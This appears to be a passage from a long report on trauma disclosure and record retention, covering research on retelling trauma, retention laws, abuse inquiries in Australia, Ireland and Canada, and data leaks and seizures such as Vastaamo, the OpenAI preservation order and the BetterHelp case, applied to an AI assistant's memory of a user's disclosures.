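Sharing what someone has disclosed can save them from retelling it, but it can also prejudice the next person who reads it. Dorney-Smith, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the views of people experiencing homelessness regarding their health and housing*, interviewed 11 men and three women living in hostels or supported housing in the UK. Several wanted services to share more information. One resident complained of having to tell everything to so many people that it was hard to remember what the first had been told. Another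 said that sharing got things done faster and saved going back and forth. A third had a brain scan in hospital, then found that the family doctor had no record of the visit.

One resident, P7 in the study, wanted the opposite. When the interviewer asked if services had shared something unhelpful, P7 replied, "I've got called a drug addict, and that sticks." Asked about sharing in general, P7 said services should do their jobs "separately and properly". Another resident had trouble after a letter with personal details went to the wrong address.

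Other interviews suggest why such a label is hard to lose. Dorney-Smith and colleagues describe diagnostic overshadowing, in which staff blame a known problem for symptoms that have another cause. One resident said doctors managed their pain terribly because every conversation returned to addiction. Another, in hospital with cancer, recalled staff saying this was what you got for snorting cocaine, which the patient had never done. The study doesn't trace these experiences to a shared record, so it isn't evidence that sharing caused them, but they illustrate what can happen once staff have the label in mind.

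Accuracy wouldn't have solved this, since 13 of the 14 residents reported addiction problems and the word "addict" would have had some basis in fact for most of them. Usefulness to the next reader matters more. A hostel can use "can't manage stairs" to choose a room, whereas "drug addict" mostly affects what staff think of the person. Some providers in Davies and colleagues' review made a similar point about survivors of violence. One objected to labelling people in crisis as mentally ill, because their abuser had probably been telling them the same thing for years.

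The number of residents on each side should not settle the matter. Retelling takes effort every time, but the person knows it is happening and can change what they say. Someone with a label in their file often isn't there when the next member of staff reads it, and may only notice that people have become less willing to help. This risk falls most heavily on people with stigmatised conditions, who may also have the most appointments and so the most retelling to do.

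An AI assistant could make the same error. If its memory summary describes Ruth as anxious and short of sleep, and she asks about chest pain in August, the assistant might attribute the pain to stress. Explaining herself again would be tiresome, but she could describe the pain to a listener with no preconceptions about her.

### Retelling for research

*Does It Hurt to Ask?*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, pooled 70 samples with more than 70,000 participants to examine how people react to taking part in trauma research. Participation caused some immediate distress, but it was rarely extreme, and people generally found the experience positive and didn't regret it. Those with a history of trauma or post-traumatic stress disorder were more upset than others, but they generally didn't regret it either.

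This is strong evidence against the idea that any question about trauma is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about clinics and housing offices, because research participants have volunteered and can usually skip a question or stop. Many only fill in a questionnaire, which involves much less than giving a full account. People who expect to find the subject unbearable can stay away. Only 29% of the Yazidi women eligible for Tran and colleagues' study took part, and one of those who did told her interviewer that talking had given her a terrible headache.

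### Retelling as treatment

In prolonged exposure, one of the best-tested treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients retell the traumatic event many times. The patient closes their eyes and describes it aloud in the present tense, often more than once in a session, then listens to a recording at home. The theory is that avoiding the memory prolongs the fear, while recalling the event in a safe place teaches the patient that remembering it is different from being in danger again. Treatment guidelines in Britain and the United States recommend this kind of therapy.

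Narrative exposure therapy, which therapists developed for survivors of war and torture, also produces a record. The patient tells their life story in order, and the therapist writes it down and reads it back at the next session so that the patient can correct it and add to it. The patient receives the finished document at the end of treatment. Neuner, Schauer and colleagues tested the therapy in a small trial, published in 2004, with 43 Sudanese refugees in a Ugandan settlement. A year after treatment, 29% of those who had received the therapy still had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with about 80% of those who had received supportive counselling or education about trauma.

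But patients can recover without retelling the trauma in detail. Cognitive processing therapy teaches them to examine beliefs such as "it was my fault", and its original version also had them write an account of the trauma. In 2008 Resick, Galovski and colleagues reported a trial in which 150 women received the full therapy, the written account alone, or the therapy without the account. All three groups improved considerably, and leaving out the account did no measurable harm.

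None of this means that the listener should forget. In exposure therapy, the therapist knows the story by the second session, and the patient repeats it because repetition is meant to help. The therapist remembers what the patient said, notices what the patient avoids and stays until the session is over. A patient who has to start again because the clinic lost the notes gets none of that support. Ruth's assistant could likewise remember her January message and still let her talk about it again whenever she wanted.

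### One session, soon afterwards

Psychological debriefing, which once seemed obviously kind, was meant to prevent lasting symptoms by having survivors talk early. Within days of an accident or disaster, a trained person would take them through what had happened, what they had thought and how they had felt, usually in a single session.

Trials of debriefing were disappointing. In 1997 Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues reported that 26% of the burn patients they had debriefed had post-traumatic stress disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those they hadn't. The debriefed patients happened to have worse burns and more distress at the start, which may explain some of the gap. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs followed road accident victims for three years and reported in 2000 that the most distressed patients stayed unwell if they had been debriefed, while similar patients who hadn't been debriefed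 recovered. Rose, Bisson and colleagues reviewed the trials in 2002, found no evidence that single-session debriefing prevented the disorder, and advised services to stop making it compulsory.

In a later trial, Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues assigned 236 survivors of recent trauma to a session that encouraged them to express their emotions, a session that gave them information, or no session. After six months the groups had similar symptoms. But among people who had been very agitated at the start, the emotional session led to more symptoms at six weeks. The session may have stirred up the memory and ended before the fear could subside, though the trial didn't test this.

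### Choice, purpose and the listener

This evidence suggests that the number of tellings matters less than whether the person chose to tell, what the telling was for, and how the listener responded. The number alone is a poor guide, since prolonged exposure can involve dozens of tellings and usually helps, while debriefing involves only one and doesn't.

But the alternative explanation doesn't easily account for the debriefing results either. Participants had agreed to take part, the sessions were meant to help them, and the listeners were trained to be supportive, so choice and kindness don't guarantee a good result. Timing matters, and so does whether people have support afterwards, as the Chilean patient's nightmares also suggest.

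The interview studies also don't prove that repetition is harmless when staff behave well. In ordinary services, people who have to tell their story more often also tend to have less choice about telling it, because each new office asks for its own reasons. Jack's growing shame could have come from the repetition, from having no say in it, or from both. Separating these causes would require varying the number of tellings while keeping the listener and the person's freedom to refuse the same, which none of these studies did.

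For everyday services, the conclusion doesn't depend on the answer. When the listener could have kept a short note with the person's consent, making that person repeat the story has a possible downside and no therapeutic benefit. But some people would rather repeat themselves than leave a record, so a service has to ask.

### Telling a machine

Every listener in these studies was a person, and none of the studies measured how repeating a disclosure to a machine affects people. It could be easier or harder than repeating it to a person. Much of the distress that Dosdale and colleagues recorded came from watching a nurse's face for signs of disbelief, and Ruth's assistant can't look doubtful or tell a neighbour what she said in the waiting room. Typing the same facts into a new chat may be only a chore if fear of the listener's reaction is the main source of distress, but if the source is the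 memory itself, Ruth may lie awake afterwards whoever or whatever received the message.

The closest clinical comparison is written exposure therapy, in which patients spend five sessions writing about their trauma, mostly without anyone responding as they write. In a 2018 trial of 126 adults, Sloan, Marx and colleagues found that it worked about as well as 12 sessions of cognitive processing therapy, and far fewer patients dropped out. People can evidently benefit from writing about a trauma without a listener's constant reactions. But those patients had chosen treatment, whereas Ruth would be typing her account because she needed a letter by Friday. The patients also had a therapist who set the task, read what they had written and checked on them afterwards.

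Studies of people who use forgetful chatbots record annoyance and sometimes hurt, but don't measure trauma symptoms. To test for these directly, researchers could give consenting users an assistant that either remembers or forgets a sensitive disclosure, then track the users' distress for several days after the subject comes up again.

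## How institutions keep, seal and destroy intimate records

Ruth's housing association also has a copy of the letter her assistant drafted, and it probably decided how long to keep such letters years before she wrote hers. Organisations that hold many personal records set these limits in a retention schedule, a table with a rule for each type of record. Whoever writes the schedule has to guess who might need a record decades later, and inquiries into child abuse have found that institutions often guessed badly.

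### How a retention schedule works

A schedule starts by sorting records into classes. Ruth's letter would go in her tenancy file, which the association keeps to manage the tenancy and answer any later dispute about it. People in England generally have six years to sue over a broken contract, so six years is a common period for keeping such files. The period runs from an event called the trigger, here the end of the tenancy. If Ruth had stayed in the old flat for another 20 years, the association would have kept her letter for 26 years. When the period ends, someone should check that no complaint or court case is still open, then destroy the file or, occasionally, pass it to an archive.

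The event that starts a retention period can matter as much as the period's length. English councils keep the file of a child in care until the child's 75th birthday, while adoption agencies keep their records for 100 years after the adoption order. The National Health Service generally keeps an adult's mental health record for 20 years after the last contact, so each new appointment restarts that period.

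A schedule covers a whole class of records, so an official who follows it can't pick out one embarrassing file to shred. But it also lets the organisation decide what happens to the letter without asking Ruth.

### What the law requires

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, lets an organisation keep data that identify someone only for as long as its purpose requires, although archives and researchers may keep them longer with safeguards. The GDPR doesn't set a number of years, and Britain kept much the same rule after leaving the EU. *Access to records* (2022), part of the final report of the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA) in England and Wales, notes that organisations set their own periods, so records that may contain information about abuse are kept for different lengths of time.

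Article 9 bans the use of special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These include the person's explicit consent, legal claims, medical care and archiving in the public interest. The article doesn't directly shorten any retention period, but an organisation that relies on consent has to stop using the data if the person withdraws that consent, unless another exception applies.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the purpose for holding it has ended or when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. An organisation can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or a legal duty, among other reasons. Ruth could ask the housing association to erase her letter, and it could lawfully refuse because a dispute about the tenancy is still possible.

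The GDPR can also prevent deletion. It counts erasure as processing, so an organisation needs a legal basis for destroying personal data just as it does for collecting them. Article 18 lets a person who needs data for a legal claim ask the organisation to keep them, without using them, once it no longer needs them itself. If the association's six years ran out while Ruth was suing, she could ask it to keep her letter.

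American health privacy rules instead divide the patient's file. HIPAA, a 1996 law on health insurance, led to special rules for psychotherapy notes, in which a mental health professional records or analyses what someone said in a counselling session. The notes qualify only if the therapist keeps them apart from the rest of the medical record. Diagnoses, symptoms, treatment plans, prescriptions and session times don't count. With some exceptions, the therapist needs the patient's written authorisation to show the notes to anyone else, and the patient has no right under HIPAA to see them. HIPAA leaves states to decide how long providers must keep medical records.

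Under these rules, another doctor could learn that Ruth has insomnia and is seeing a therapist without reading what her former partner did to her. An assistant could similarly keep a short summary for everyday requests and store the full account separately. HIPAA seldom requires this of the companies that run assistants, because it binds health providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. These companies also have little reason to copy the rule that keeps patients from reading the therapist's notes.

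### Decades for people who take decades to tell

Survivors who spoke privately to Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, which finished its work in December 2017, had taken an average of 23.9 years to tell anyone about the abuse. By then, an institution following an ordinary retention schedule might have destroyed every record of who worked there. The commission therefore recommended that institutions working with children keep records of actual or alleged sexual abuse for at least 45 years. According to *Royal Commissions & Commissions of Inquiry*, a page by Tasmania's Office of the State Archivist, the commission made this recommendation because victims may disclose late and they need time to sue.

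Governments largely followed this advice. The National Archives of Australia (2018) made 45 years the minimum for federal agencies and told them to keep for 100 years the case files of children who had been in their care. New South Wales accepted all five of the commission's recommendations on records, some only in principle, according to NSW State Archives and Records' *Government response to recommendations of the Royal Commission*. Victoria had abolished time limits for suing over child sexual abuse in 2015. Public Record Office Victoria's *About the Royal Commission* says that public offices must therefore keep, for at least the child's lifetime, records reasonably likely to be needed in such a case.

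Rules like these are hard to apply before anyone has made an allegation. A staff rota or a list of children at a summer camp looks trivial until someone reports abuse there. The council of Australasian government archives has issued guidance on identifying records that "may become relevant" to an incident (CAARA, 2024). An institution that follows this guidance closely will keep more records about more people, most of whom were never abused.

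IICSA recommended keeping records for 75 years, longer than the Australians had, with reviews during that time. It had found police investigations that suffered because institutions had destroyed records as their policies required. One survivor's application for criminal injuries compensation failed because the police and court records were gone after more than 50 years. "So I just gave up," the survivor told the inquiry. Others wanted the records for themselves, to understand decisions about their care or why the abuse had been able to continue, and one called the effort to get them "a war of attrition".

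The inquiry argued that keeping records for 75 years is compatible with data protection law because the purpose of keeping them lasts that long. It took the figure from the rule for children in care, but didn't specify in its recommendation when the period starts. If abuse were alleged when a child was ten, the file would be kept until the survivor was 75 if the period ran from birth, or 85 if it ran from the allegation.

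IICSA could only make recommendations, but while it was sitting, destroying a record that might be relevant to it was an offence. That protection ended when the inquiry closed. The Key, an information service for school leaders, told schools in *You're no longer required to indefinitely retain records on child sexual abuse* that this duty had ended and that they should treat sexual abuse allegations like other allegations against staff. Under government guidance, schools in England should keep records of allegations against staff until the accused reaches pension age, or for ten years if that is longer. If a seven-year-old accuses a teacher of 62, the school could destroy its record when the child is 17.

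### Canada's promise of confidentiality

Canada is about to destroy most of its largest collection of testimony about abuse. From the 1860s to the 1990s, more than 150,000 Indigenous children had to attend residential schools that the government funded and religious organisations ran. Thousands suffered physical, psychological or sexual abuse. A 2006 settlement set up the Independent Assessment Process, through which more than 38,000 people applied for compensation. They described the abuse in writing and, unless the claim settled early, at a private hearing where an adjudicator tested their credibility and assessed the harm.

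The federal government and the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission wanted to preserve the records as history. The chief adjudicator, several Catholic organisations and the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations chiefs, wanted them destroyed. In 2014 an Ontario judge ordered them destroyed after 15 years, except where a survivor chose to preserve their own. A group of lawyers in the case wanted them destroyed after two years instead. The Supreme Court of Canada ended the dispute in *Canada (P.G.) c. Fontaine* (2017), upholding the 15-year period and each survivor's right to choose.

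The court treated this mainly as a question of what the parties had agreed. Survivors and the people they accused had relied on confidentiality, and the process couldn't have worked without it. Federal privacy law would have protected the testimony for only 20 years after a person's death, and might have let an accused person ask what the accuser had said about them. The judges accepted that some claimants who had already died might have wanted their records preserved. They thought losing those records was a lesser injustice than disclosing testimony that most participants had expected to stay secret.

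However, a guide to the application form told claimants that the government currently kept such information in the National Archives for 30 years. The court gave the guide no weight, because the settlement took precedence and the passage was apparently copied from an earlier scheme. The court may have read the contract correctly, but a survivor who had read only the guide would have expected an archive to hold the testimony.

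Survivors wanted different things. According to iNFOnews, many had told the chief adjudicator, Dan Shapiro, that they wouldn't have taken part without a promise of secrecy "even from their families and even after their deaths". Windspeaker reported that some claimants asked for their transcripts so they could burn them in ceremony, while others wanted copies in case they later decided to tell their children. The 15-year rule allows both, as long as the survivor knows about the choice.

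Few survivors seem to have used it. The journalist Connie Walker (2026) reports in *Feds launch new IAP notice program* that only 109 have preserved their records, about three in every thousand. This doesn't show that the others want their records destroyed. The Yellowhead Institute, a research centre that studies the records, says many survivors still don't know they have a choice. The first notice campaign, in 2019, used advertising, a website and packages for Indigenous communities, and sent letters to just 34 survivors, all outside Canada. Experts had recommended meetings in the communities, but the judge approved a plan without them because of concerns about confidentiality, which had encouraged people to testify but later made them hard to consult. A booklet from the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation (NCTR, 2022) explains that if a survivor dies or loses the capacity to decide,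 nobody else can choose for them.

The remaining records are due for destruction on 19 September 2027. A draft resolution would have the Assembly of First Nations withdraw its support for the destruction and seek a delay, according to Walker's *Resolution calls for AFN to reverse position in IAP court case* (2026). Chiefs are due to consider it at an assembly from 6 to 10 December 2026. The resolution also asks for independent reviewers to search the testimony for information about children's deaths and burials, because evidence about unmarked graves has continued to emerge since 2017. Survivors gave this testimony to get compensation, but it might now help find missing children.

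Survivors also gave more than 7,000 statements to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. In its *Statement on Survivor Testimony and Independent Assessment Process (IAP) Records*, the NCTR promises never to destroy them, because the commission collected them to create a historical record. A survivor may have described the same beating to the commission and to an adjudicator. The centre will preserve the statement to the commission, but the account given to the adjudicator will be destroyed unless the survivor acts.

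### The recordings that Ireland deleted and recovered

In Ireland's mother and baby homes, unmarried women gave birth and were often then separated from their children. A state commission investigated 18 homes, and 550 people told their stories to its Confidential Committee. Staff recorded the interviews, checked their written accounts against the recordings and then deleted the recordings. The commission said in its final report that witnesses had known the recordings would be deleted, but some witnesses disputed this, according to BBC News' *Mother-and-baby homes*.

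In January 2021 Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2021), asked the mother and baby homes commission for its lawful basis for destroying electronic recordings. In the *Report to the Gardaí and the DPC* (2021), survivors' advocates at the Clann Project urged people to complain to the regulator and the police. The Irish Times' *Deleted testimony from mother and baby home survivors can be recovered* reported that the homes commission maintained it should destroy the tapes for "legal and moral reasons".

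The commission also said it had preserved what mattered, because staff had heard every witness, documented the accounts accurately and published a summary. But without the recordings, a witness who thought the summary was wrong could not prove it. Interviewers' notes can omit a good deal even when they are meant to be verbatim, so it was reasonable for witnesses to want to check.

On 22 February 2021 the commission told the government that it had recovered the recordings from backup tapes stored off site. The Department of Children's *Statement on Mother and Baby Homes Confidential Committee Audio Recordings* says an expert tested a random sample and found it audible. The department took over the archive when the commission dissolved on 28 February, and former residents could then request their recordings and transcripts, as a minister told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021).

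The recordings that survived deletion helped witnesses who wanted their testimony back. But about 80 of the 550 witnesses had asked the commission to remove their identities from their interviews, and the recordings of any who had spoken because they expected them to be destroyed were now in a government archive. The commission could have avoided wronging either group by asking each witness before the interview what should happen to the recording.

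Ireland had also tried sealing records, a middle course between keeping and destroying them. In 2020 the government backed legislation under which, it said, the commission's records would stay sealed for 30 years. It argued to the Oireachtas (2020) that the records were confidential because the commission had heard evidence in private. The Irish Examiner reported that this contradicted the regulator's advice about people's access to their own data. Sealing can keep strangers from reading about a woman, but if it also applies to her, she can't read her own story even though officials still hold it.

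By May 2021 the government accepted that people could request their own data, but wider access remains in dispute. The Irish Times' *Records of children ‘boarded out’ from religious institutions to be withheld* (2026) reports that the government plans to keep personal data out of a public archive on institutional abuse. Withholding this data from the public is easier to justify than sealing records from survivors, because the public can learn about the institutions without knowing who lived in them. Burial records are a more difficult case. The Irish Times' *Application to unseal Bessborough mother and baby home burial records* (2026) reports that a request is planned to open the burial records of one home in Cork. The location of more than 800 children and 19 women who spent time there remains unknown.

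In both Canada and Ireland, most people made no active choice. About 0.3% of the Canadian claimants chose preservation, and about 15% of the Irish witnesses asked for redaction. These are different choices, and people who made neither may have agreed with the default, not known they had a choice, or wanted never to think about the matter again. Whatever the reason, the default determined what happened to most people's records. AI companies should expect the same, since most users will probably never open the memory settings.

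### What care leavers find in their files

Adults who spent part of their childhood in care often have nobody to ask about it, so the council's file may be their only source. MIRRA, a project at University College London led by Elizabeth Shepherd with Victoria Hoyle and others, studied these files with care leavers, including some who worked as researchers. People turned to their files to find out why they had gone into care, who had looked after them and what had happened to their families. If the council had lost or destroyed the file, they might never find out.

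Files that survived could also disappoint the people who had grown up in care, because social workers had written them to manage cases and justify decisions. They described meetings, placements and bad behaviour at length but contained little of what the child had said or enjoyed. Some of the language was cold or judgemental. Before releasing a file, staff also removed information about other people, who might include the reader's parents and siblings. IICSA heard similar complaints about unexplained redactions, and warned that reading the records could bring back traumatic memories. Find & Connect, an Australian service for people who grew up in care, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that poor records had worsened the distress of many survivors.

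Keeping records longer can't fix this, because it only preserves the official's version. People can ask an organisation to correct mistakes, as the Irish minister pointed out to the witnesses, but a correction can't restore a conversation that nobody wrote down. The MIRRA researchers argue that children should take part in making their own records.

An assistant has an advantage here because its stored chats contain the user's own words. It would lose that advantage if the company deleted old chats and kept only the memory summary. Ruth would then have the software's description of a woman who fled a violent partner, but nothing she wrote about it herself. The summary is safer to keep than the chats, so the company could offer her a copy of the chats before deleting them.

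### Whether an assistant has anything to account for

The different periods make more sense when set beside the purposes behind them.

| Purpose | Example | How long the purpose lasts | Does it apply to Ruth's January message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an institution to account | Australian abuse records | As long as victims may disclose or sue | Only if the assistant's own conduct is in question |
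| Learning about one's childhood | English care files | The person's lifetime | No, she remembers the events |
| Deciding a claim | Canadian compensation hearings | Until the claim and any appeal end | Yes, this is close to her transfer request |
| Public history | Canadian truth commission | Indefinitely | No, she never agreed to it |
| Checking a written account | Irish recordings | Until the person has checked it | Yes, until she approves the letter |

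The longest retention periods apply where an institution had power over someone. A school or a children's home decided where a child slept and which adults could be alone with them, and its files may be the only evidence of how it used that power. Ruth's assistant didn't decide whether she could move, so if she wants to challenge the housing association, the association's file will be much more useful than a chat about how to word the letter.

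The March conversation is different. If Ruth hints that she wants to die and the assistant answers badly, she or her family may want to hold the company responsible, and they would need both sides of the exchange, which a saved memory doesn't preserve. Accountability could justify keeping a locked copy of the conversation for a limited time, but not using it in the assistant's later answers. Keeping the copy also creates a conflict of interest, since the company would be storing evidence against itself. A longer retention period would reduce the temptation to delete that evidence too soon, but also leave more time for a leak or a court demand.

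The Australian argument about delayed disclosure is harder to dismiss. A 15-year-old might tell an assistant about abuse at home and then tell nobody else until she was nearly 40. Her chat could be the earliest record that she complained. But the company can't know which chats will matter, so it would have to keep everyone's for decades, including those of people who spoke only because they expected to delete them. The Australian duty also falls on institutions that work with children, whereas the company would mostly be storing evidence against other people. It would be better to let her download the chat and keep it wherever she thinks is safe. Judging by Canada, few teenagers would do so, and some evidence would be lost.

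An assistant needs most disclosures only to help with a task, and the user could often say when that need will end. Ruth's account of the violence has served its purpose once she has her new flat and no longer needs to appeal. Her instruction to keep the new address private serves another purpose, and should last as long as her former partner is a danger to her. She gave the assistant both in one conversation, but a single expiry date would either delete the instruction too early or keep the account too long.

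## Cases of confided records being leaked, seized or read at home

An expiry date protects Ruth only if it comes before someone else gets hold of the record. Thieves, courts and abusive partners have obtained things that people said in confidence, and one counselling company gave its clients' disclosures to advertising platforms. The known cases show how this happens but not how often, because they came to light when somebody noticed and a court, regulator or researcher took an interest. That can take a long time. The patients of one Finnish company didn't find out for almost two years that a thief had their therapy notes.

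### Therapy notes stolen in Finland

Vastaamo ran psychotherapy centres and kept its patients' personal details and session notes in one database. Therapists needed the notes to continue treatment, and Finnish law requires providers to keep patient records for decades. According to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026), the courts found that Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into the database and downloaded it in November 2018. The database covered about 33,000 people.

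Vastaamo had left out basic security measures. The Finnish regulator fined it €608,000 and concluded that it must have known by March 2019 that the data had been lost, as EDPB's *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* (2022) reports. Vastaamo told the regulator 18 months later, after the attacker had made contact.

According to the prosecutors' account in the trial court's judgment (Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus, *Tuomio R 23/3965*, 2024), Kivimäki demanded 40 bitcoins from the company, then worth about €366,000. When it refused, he published 100 patients' records on 21 October 2020 and another 100 the next day. He then wrote a series of commands to release 100 more each day, but made a mistake and published everything at once. On 24 October he wrote to the patients themselves, demanding €200 or €500 each to keep their notes off the internet,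 although he had already published them. The charges list 20 people who paid and 20,745 failed attempts.

The trial court convicted Kivimäki in 2024 and called the crimes "ruthless", Newsday reported. An appeal court raised his sentence to six years and 11 months in February 2026, and in July the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, so the conviction is final. Kivimäki, who denies the crimes, had been free since September 2025. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that police now want him back in prison and that his lawyer believes he is abroad. Vastaamo's former chief executive received a suspended sentence for data protection failures, but an appeal court overturned his conviction, according to CyberMaterial's *Court Clears Former Vastaamo CEO*.

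More than 24,000 people reported extortion demands. *Crisis Communication in the Face of Data Breaches* (2024) also mentions press reports of suspected suicides, though it doesn't confirm any. Leaked notes can also put patients in danger from their abusers. *Cybersecurity*, a paper on digital mental health services, points out that people name their abusers in therapy.

Finland's compensation for victims of the Vastaamo data breach is low. The Insurance Court settled on €1,000 to €2,000 for each victim's suffering, depending on how sensitive the therapy information was (Piiroinen, 2026, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*). The State Treasury pays for distress caused by extortion or attempted extortion, but not for distress at the theft or publication itself.

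The court's scale suggests that shorter records would have done less damage. A note reading "Insomnia, fortnightly sessions" is less useful to a blackmailer than what the patient said about her father, though some people would still have paid to hide that they had seen a therapist at all. Earlier deletion would have helped only patients whose notes were gone by November 2018, because deleting notes after that would not have removed them from the thief's copy.

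An AI company's stored memories would be at least as convenient for a thief. Loomba and Leong note in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that these memories are typically kept in searchable storage that can identify the user, much like an ordinary database. A thief could search for "affair" or "suicidal" without reading unrelated memories.

Chatbot conversations have also become public without being stolen. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them intensely personal. Users had created links to share the chats and ticked a box that made them discoverable, probably without realising what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option. Sharing only a summary would have exposed less, but deleting a chat after a stranger had copied it would not have removed the copy.

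### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging among other things that its models could reproduce the newspaper's articles word for word. Users' conversations, including deleted ones, might contain evidence of this, so in May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, notes that the order covered temporary chats, which users had chosen because they weren't supposed to last.

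If Ruth had deleted her message that summer, a court order would have required OpenAI to keep it. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered free accounts and Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, but not the versions sold to large businesses and universities. OpenAI also had agreements with some business customers not to store their prompts or its answers, so it had no record of these to preserve.

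OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Ruth's chats would therefore have become deletable again. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the newspapers had named. In October 2025 it said that only a small legal and security team could open the preserved chats and that it wasn't handing them over to anyone "at this time".

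The newspapers also wanted chats that OpenAI had stored as usual. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI later resisted handing over the full 20 million, arguing that 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case. The judge ordered it to produce them all in anonymised form. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI hadn't explained how this endangered users' privacy when a protective order already restricted what the newspapers could do with the chats.

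That order makes strangers less likely to misuse the chats, but anonymising them may not hide who wrote them. If the software removed Ruth's name and address, her message would still describe four years of violence, a son and a request to a particular kind of landlord, so someone who knew her could recognise it as hers.

The documented harm from the preservation order is that OpenAI had to keep chats for months or longer after people had deleted them on the promise that they would be gone within 30 days. No outsider is known to have read them. Deleting a chat protected it only if it had left OpenAI's systems before the order arrived. After that, the only protection was not to have stored it. The newspapers were looking for ChatGPT's exact words, so they would have had much less reason to ask for old chats if OpenAI had kept only summaries.

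### Chats seized in a criminal case

In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena, the American executive Bradley Heppner used Claude to work out how he might defend himself. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When the FBI searched his home, it took about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. His lawyers argued that legal privilege barred prosecutors from reading them.

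In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect Heppner's chats with Claude. The privilege covers confidential communication between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to third parties, including government regulators. The judge thought the purpose of the chats was a closer question, but Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. For the same reason, the chats didn't count as work product, a separate protection for material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case. Heppner also lost any privilege over information from his lawyers that he had typed into the chats.

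The ruling is narrower than some reports suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that the judge applied ordinary privilege rules and did not decide that using AI always gives up privilege. He left open whether privilege might protect someone who used Claude on a lawyer's instructions. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* contrasts the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected AI-assisted work product. Other judges don't have to follow either ruling.

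Part of Rakoff's reasoning applies beyond legal advice. He quoted the argument that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", which a user can't have with Claude. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege in federal cases for what patients tell their psychotherapists. Someone who told an assistant the same things would probably have no such protection under Rakoff's approach.

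The FBI found the documents in Heppner's home, so better deletion at Anthropic wouldn't have helped him. He couldn't safely have destroyed them either, since destroying evidence after a subpoena can be a crime. Keeping only a summary would have helped him little, because a page outlining his defence could be as useful to a prosecutor as the whole conversation.

### Counselling notes in rape cases

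Courts were hearing disputes over what people who report rape had said in confidence long before chatbots existed. Rape cases often depend on whether the jury believes the complainant, so defence lawyers look for earlier accounts she gave that differ from her testimony, including in her counsellor's notes. The counsellor wrote those notes to remember what to work on next, and may have recorded "blames herself" without the explanation that followed. A counsellor would recognise self-blame as a common reaction to rape, but a defence lawyer could present it to a jury as doubt about what happened.

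In England and Wales, the police usually ask for counselling notes during the investigation. In 2022 the UK's data protection regulator told them to stop collecting excessive amounts of personal information about people who report rape. A 2024 Act requires police to presume that a request for counselling notes is unnecessary, and to consider whether the notes are likely to have substantial value as evidence. Support organisations say some people put off counselling until after the trial, or drop the case, to keep their notes out of it.

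A crisis centre in Windsor, Ontario, tried to protect clients' records by shredding them. In 1992 a woman asked the centre how to report a former teacher for abusing her in the 1960s. A social worker took about ten pages of notes and warned her that a court could demand them, and she said that was all right. The centre later destroyed the notes under its policy of shredding files in cases that involved the police. When the defence asked for them, the trial judge halted the prosecution. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that decision by five votes to four in *R. v. Carosella* (1997). The majority held that the accused had lost his chance to test her account against the notes, while the minority objected that nobody could show they would have helped him.

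Deleting the notes therefore harmed the woman more than keeping them might have. She had accepted the risk that a court would see them, and the centre's policy overrode her choice. A short summary written at the time might have exposed less and still given the court something to examine, though nobody could have checked what it left out.

Canada also passed a law in 1997 that makes judges weigh the complainant's privacy before they let the defence see her counselling notes, diaries or other records in which she has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Rakoff decided that Heppner had no such expectation in his chats with Claude. If a Canadian court took the same view of chatbots, a woman's chats with an assistant could have less protection than her paper diary.

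Prosecutors might charge Ruth's former partner, and his lawyers could ask for her January chat. A note reading "Safety risk from a former partner" would give them little to compare with her statement. If she wants to delete the full account, she should do it as part of routinely clearing old chats, well before any case begins. Once the police are involved, she should ask a solicitor before deleting it.

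### What BetterHelp told Facebook

A company can also disclose confidences as part of its ordinary business. BetterHelp, an American online counselling service, asked people who signed up to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health so that it could match them with a therapist, and promised to keep this information private. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, accused BetterHelp of using the information for advertising.

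According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of more than seven million customers and visitors to Facebook in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook matched over four million of them to its own accounts. BetterHelp also told Facebook which people had reported being in therapy before, so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's advertisements to similar people. Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo also received data. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp had left most decisions about its Facebook advertising to a recent graduate with little training in protecting health information.

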